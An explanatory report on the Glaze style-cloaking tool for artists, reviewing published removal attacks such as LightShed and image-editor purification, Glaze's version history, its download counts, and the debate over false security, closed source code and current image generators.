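The team's technical objection was that removing the cloak also damages the art. The method replaces parts of the picture with a model's predictions of what belongs there, so it discards some of the artist's work along with the cloak. The more of the cloak a mimic removes, the less of the original style is left to learn. According to the team, the damage is worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Art with flat colours and little texture is easier to clean, especially in styles the generator already reproduces well, such as anime and cartoons.

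The user study only partly supports this objection. Imitations from purified art won 39.4% of votes on quality and 41.6% on style against imitations from clean art, which suggests a modest loss. They should have lost by much more if purification destroyed most of what makes a style recognisable. However, an average over ten artists could hide severe damage to a few heavily textured styles. The team supported its objection with example images, but the first ones overstated the damage because they came from its own version of the attack. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team acknowledged that the original attack produced better pictures.

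The Glaze team's replies to the two attacks also differ on which artists are safest. The team found that smooth painting styles were hard to purify with IMPRESS, but said that smooth, flat styles were the most vulnerable to the later method. Both can be true, since the methods work differently, but an artist whose style resists one attack cannot assume that it will resist the next.

### LightShed

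The attack in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on protection tools being freely available. Anyone can run such a tool on ordinary pictures to get as many matched pairs of original and protected images as they need. A model trained on these pairs can learn what the added changes tend to look like, detect them in a new image and remove them. Glaze computes a different cloak for each artwork, but that doesn't prevent this kind of attack if the cloaks have features in common.

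LightShed detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade, the Chicago team's other tool, and never flagged a clean one. This is the figure most often cited for LightShed. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed is also effective against Glaze, but neither their abstract nor the project page gives a figure for it. The project page concludes that neither tool can reliably prevent AI models from training on artists' work.

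In a separate test at the University of California, Davis, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) ran LightShed without retraining it. Their paper, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, lists detection rates of 50.0% for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for the two combined, presented as results for images protected with the actual tools. But that part of the study included only nine images protected with Glaze alone, and no whole number of detections out of nine gives 50.0%.

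The figures do fit another experiment in the same paper. The researchers combined six kinds of noise, six masks and eight strengths to make 288 test images, or 48 for each kind of noise. Detecting 24 of 48 gives 50.0%, and 45 of 48 gives 93.8%. In a later version, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma say the rates come from this experiment. The 50.0% therefore seems to measure how often LightShed detected Glaze's changes after the researchers masked them and altered their strength. It is not a detection rate for artwork simply run through Glaze. According to the text, which contradicts the table, LightShed detected noise derived from Glaze in nearly all cases.

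Martin and colleagues found that Glaze's changes follow the edges, shading and geometry of the underlying picture and do not resemble random noise. Their sample was small, but a program might learn to recognise cloaks from this kind of regularity.

Removal is a greater threat to artists than detection because it makes the cloaked pictures usable for training again. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creatives need to know "they are still at risk". A company that detected Glaze and threw out the cloaked pictures would leave them out of its training data, which is what many artists want. The artist would lose only if the company then trained on older, uncloaked pictures.

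### Tests since version 2.1

The Glaze team responded to Hönig and colleagues with version 2.1, which targeted their methods. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal model trained on images protected with 2.1 and reports "promising results". This gives some reason to doubt that the update solved the problem, but it is hard to tell from that phrase how much protection 2.1 still offers.

More recent work suggests that removal is getting easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues used general-purpose AI image editors to remove six protection schemes from images, without training the editors on any of them. The more capable editors generally removed protection better. In a user study on Mist, the editors produced high-quality images that kept the expected style and content, and clearly outperformed LightShed.

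Glaze was not among the six schemes, as the researchers favoured those with public code and Glaze's code is not public. Mist is still relevant because it also works by misleading the encoder, and Hönig and colleagues had found both tools vulnerable to the same methods. The 2026 results are indirect evidence about Glaze, but they fit the warning that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave about faces, since an artwork cloaked in 2023 can now be attacked with image editors that did not exist when the artist posted it.

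## Where the two sides disagree, and how Glaze was updated

The Glaze team accepts that some attacks work and that others will follow. It responds by updating the program, so its disagreement with the critics depends partly on what the updates have changed.

### Releases since March 2023

The team released a beta version in March 2023. *Glaze protects artists' images from 'unethical AI models'* (Thacker, 2023) reported that the highest quality setting took about an hour per image on a laptop. Users also chose an intensity, and higher settings usually left more visible marks. The program then estimated how well the cloak would work and warned users if it seemed too weak.

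Version 1.0 followed in late June 2023. It concentrated the changes in parts of a picture where people notice them less, and it worked better on the flat colours of comics and anime. According to Thacker, it also offered "limited protection" against image-to-image tools, which make a new picture from an existing one and a text prompt.

Many artists worked on phones, tablets or older computers that could not run Glaze well. In August 2023 the team launched WebGlaze, a free service that cloaks uploaded pictures on a server and emails them back. Artists need an invitation, which the team gives only to people who do not use generative AI, and each account has daily and weekly limits.

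That October, the University of Chicago team removed the automatic strength check from WebGlaze. The check measured how much of the target style appeared in imitations but not how much of the artist's own style remained, so a picture could pass with weak protection. WebGlaze now suggests an intensity based on the broad style of the first picture a user uploads.

Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) dates the version 2.0 changes to 15 April 2024, though it lists them under the wrong version number. The team said 2.0 left fainter marks and gave stronger protection against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, especially for smooth-surfaced art such as anime. According to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI 'style cloaking' tool Glaze 2.0*, version 2.0 ran about 50% faster on most computers and more than five times faster on recent Macs. Macs with Intel processors stayed on version 1.1.1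 at first.

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in June 2024 in response to Hönig and colleagues. Wikipedia's *Draft:Glaze (software)*, a weak source, gives the date as 19 June. The team called the changes "short term tweaks" and said it was planning a stronger update against similar attacks.

The newest version on the Glaze Project's website in early November 2026 was 2.2, which runs on Windows and supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. The project gives no release date, but 2.2 is probably no older than January 2025, when Nvidia began selling those cards. The announcement mentions no change to the cloak, so the last improvement in protection the team has announced on the site dates from June 2024. The project has not shut down, though. IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI* lists a talk by Zhao in September 2026 on lessons from Glaze and the team's other tools.

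### Downloads

Glaze reached 1 million downloads by July 2023, according to Shan's USENIX slides (2023), and 2.3 million by March 2024, according to the technology site VentureBeat. Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department around September 2024, reported 3.75 million. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao says Glaze had five million downloads in its first 21 months, which would be by about December 2024. The undated article also gives a later count of almost seven million.

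These figures exclude Nightshade. They do not show how many artists use Glaze, because one person may download several versions, another may try the program only once, and artists who use only WebGlaze are not counted. Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* reports thousands of WebGlaze users at a time when Glaze had 1.3 million downloads.

### Is weak protection better than none?

The Glaze team compares its program to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people find useful although none stops everything. Shan made the same comparison in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, saying firewalls still stop "a good amount" of attacks. On this view, a cloak is worth having if it defeats mimics who don't know how to remove it or won't make the effort.

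Hönig and colleagues argue that the tools give artists "a false sense of security". The Glaze team took this to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release it. In their abstract, Hönig and colleagues give the more restrained warning that such tools cannot reliably protect artists, and they call for other kinds of protection.

A weak cloak does little harm to an artist who would have posted the picture anyway. It takes some processing time and leaves faint marks, but it gives a mimic nothing extra. It can harm artists who post work they would otherwise have kept offline. This group could be large, since about half of the surveyed artists who posted online had cut back or removed work, or expected to.

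An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose 100 artists use Glaze, of whom 80 would have posted their work anyway and 20 post only because they trust the cloak. If mimics target one portfolio in ten, there would be eight cases of mimicry without Glaze. With Glaze, mimics target ten portfolios, so the cloak has to stop more than two attempts to reduce the total. Stopping five would leave five cases, but stopping only one would leave nine, one more than without Glaze. The calculation leaves out what the other 20 artists gain by showing their work, which may justify the risk for some of them.

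Nobody seems to have measured how Glaze changes what artists post. One artist, Zakuga, told Scientific American that cloaking tools had brought some comfort, and Shan listed improved morale among artists as one result of releasing Glaze. Feeling safer could lead artists to post more, but neither source covers whether it did.

Demand for WebGlaze is another hint that some artists expected more from Glaze than it was built to do. According to the technology site The Decoder, requests surged after Meta announced plans to train AI on its users' data, and some artists waited weeks or months for access. They may have wanted to keep posting on Meta's platforms without giving the company usable work, but the training Meta planned was much broader than the fine-tuning that Glaze is meant to disrupt. Shan's slides show that the team had considered before release that Glaze "could be misunderstood".

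The Glaze Project warns on its main page that Glaze is not permanent and describes the two known attacks. The same page says that compressing a picture, resizing it or adding noise does not break Glaze, even though one of the attacks adds noise and then runs an upscaler. These statements are compatible because noise alone does much less than the combination, but an artist who read only the claim about noise could easily overestimate Glaze's protection.

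An artist who understands the general risk still can't check whether a particular picture is protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by applying six protection methods, none of them Glaze, at nine strengths to 300 artworks. They set the pass mark where human raters judged about half of a model's imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. When every artwork got the same method and strength, 17.8% fell below the mark on one measure of style, as did 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect.

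The researchers then built a program that predicts the result from the picture and a short trial cloak, without fine-tuning a model. Using it to choose a method and strength for each artwork cut the failures to 3.8% at the same average visibility. The program can also warn an artist when no setting is likely to be enough. A reliable warning in Glaze would weaken the false-security argument, because artists could hold back the pictures it flagged. But it would not make the cloak itself more effective, and when Kang and colleagues assumed a mimic who used strong purification, few artworks passed at any setting.

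To test whether access to WebGlaze changes what artists post, researchers could compare posts by artists on its waiting list with posts by similar artists who already had access. If access made no difference, there would be little support for the critics' main worry. If artists with access posted much more, researchers would next need to find out how many mimics try to remove cloaks, which nobody appears to have measured either.

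### Can updates repair the protection?

The comparison with spam filters works less well for updates. The Glaze team says artists will "re-glaze their images as needed", but this helps only against mimics who have not already saved the earlier versions.

Re-glazing also takes time. Zhao told VentureBeat that version 2.0 took about two minutes per image on some older graphics cards and 30 seconds on others. At those speeds, an artist with 500 pictures would need about four to 17 hours to process them each time, and would then have to upload them all again. Artists who depend on WebGlaze would have to stay within its limits.

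Hönig and colleagues write that Glaze 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, while The Decoder reported that they had criticised the changes as insufficient. These accounts can both be true if the update stops the published methods but not close variants.

The Glaze team had tested a mimic who compressed cloaked pictures as JPEG files and then enlarged them with an AI upscaler, and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler exaggerated the blocky marks left by compression. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, so the researchers added noise instead of compressing, which turned the failed attack into their most successful single method.

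Updates are therefore most useful to artists whose new work matters more than their old work, and only for as long as each version lasts. Independent testers could measure this by cloaking the same pictures with versions 1.1.1, 2.1 and 2.2, attacking them with each year's new methods, and having artists judge the imitations blind. A version that held up for several years would protect a new picture for much of the time it brings in work. If it failed within months, artists would have to keep cloaking their work again and would still leave behind weakly protected copies.

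### Should the code stay closed?

The Glaze Project offers Glaze for free but keeps its source code private "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed around a particular defence. Someone with the code could see which feature extractor Glaze uses and how an update changed the cloak, and test attacks faster.

But some attacks, such as LightShed, need only the finished program, which they use to make pairs of clean and protected pictures. At 30 seconds per image, one computer could make 10,000 pairs in about three and a half days. Martin and colleagues note that Foerster's team found patterns recurring across Glaze's cloaks. Keeping the code closed did not prevent this, though it may have slowed the work.

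Secrecy has also made Glaze harder to evaluate. Cao and colleagues had to write their own version, Hönig and colleagues could test only the finished program, and Pleimling and colleagues left Glaze out. *StyleProtect* (2025), which presents a rival tool, included Glaze in a speed comparison but ran it on an ordinary Intel processor, so the timing is a poor guide to Glaze's speed on a graphics card. As a result, artists have less independent evidence about Glaze than about some tools that fewer people use.

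The Glaze team had already published the original algorithm, so it intended secrecy to be an extra obstacle, not the basis of the protection. Secrecy may matter more for versions 2.0 and 2.1, because the public descriptions of their changes are much briefer.

An experiment could measure how much keeping the source code secret protects Glaze. Two equally skilled groups would get the same time to defeat it, one with the source code and the other with only the program. If they did about equally well, the secrecy would mainly be hindering outside testers. If the group with the code did much better, the Glaze team could still let selected researchers inspect it in confidence. Cao's and Hönig's groups have already shared their attack code with the Glaze team.

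### Does Glaze cover the way people copy styles now?

In 2024 Zhao told VentureBeat that Stable Diffusion was "by far the primary way that people mimic artists". He said there was no easy way to mimic them with DALL·E 3, Adobe's Firefly or Google's Gemini. The focus on fine-tuning Stable Diffusion made sense at the time, but commercial image generators have since made copying an artist's style much easier.

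In March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Many uploaded a photograph and asked for a Ghibli version. The model could already draw in that style, so they didn't need to fine-tune it. For this reason, the Glaze Project lists popular kinds of anime among the styles that Glaze does little to protect. Cloaking new Ghibli stills would not have removed what the model had learned from older ones.

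The Ghibli images are therefore poor evidence about Glaze's value to a little-known illustrator whose style no model has learned, but they do show that the best-known styles need some other protection. According to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, OpenAI said it would block certain prompts that imitate living artists. A company can enforce such a rule on its own service, but not on an open model running on someone else's computer.

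Copying from a reference image is a more direct challenge for lesser-known artists. The mimic uploads one of the artist's pictures and asks for a new scene in the same style. The generator runs the picture through its own encoder and uses the result as a guide, without further training. A cloak can interfere only if it also misleads that encoder, and the companies that run the leading generators do not publish theirs. In the Glaze team's 2023 tests, cloaks made with one extractor still worked against another, which gives some hope, but those tests involved fine-tuning and much older models.

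The team has claimed only partial protection against copying without fine-tuning. According to CG Channel, it described the protection against image-to-image tools as "limited protection" in version 1.0 and "some protection" at the time of 2.0. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) includes Glaze in tests of editing without fine-tuning, but uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. It also counts an edit as successful if the output looks realistic and follows the prompt, whether or not it captures an artist's style.

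Fine-tuning also needs fewer pictures than it did in 2023, when it took about 20. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on a single artwork and cite several earlier methods that can reproduce a style from one. Partial cloaking is therefore less useful than it looked in the 2023 tests, because a mimic who needs only one picture can choose an old, unprotected one.

A test on current image generators is still missing. Researchers could take work by artists whose styles the models do not know, upload cloaked and uncloaked versions as references, and have other artists choose the closer imitation without knowing which version it was based on. If the cloaked references produced clearly worse copies, Glaze would still be useful against more than fine-tuning. If artists could not tell the difference, its value would depend on how many mimics still fine-tune models when they could upload a picture instead.
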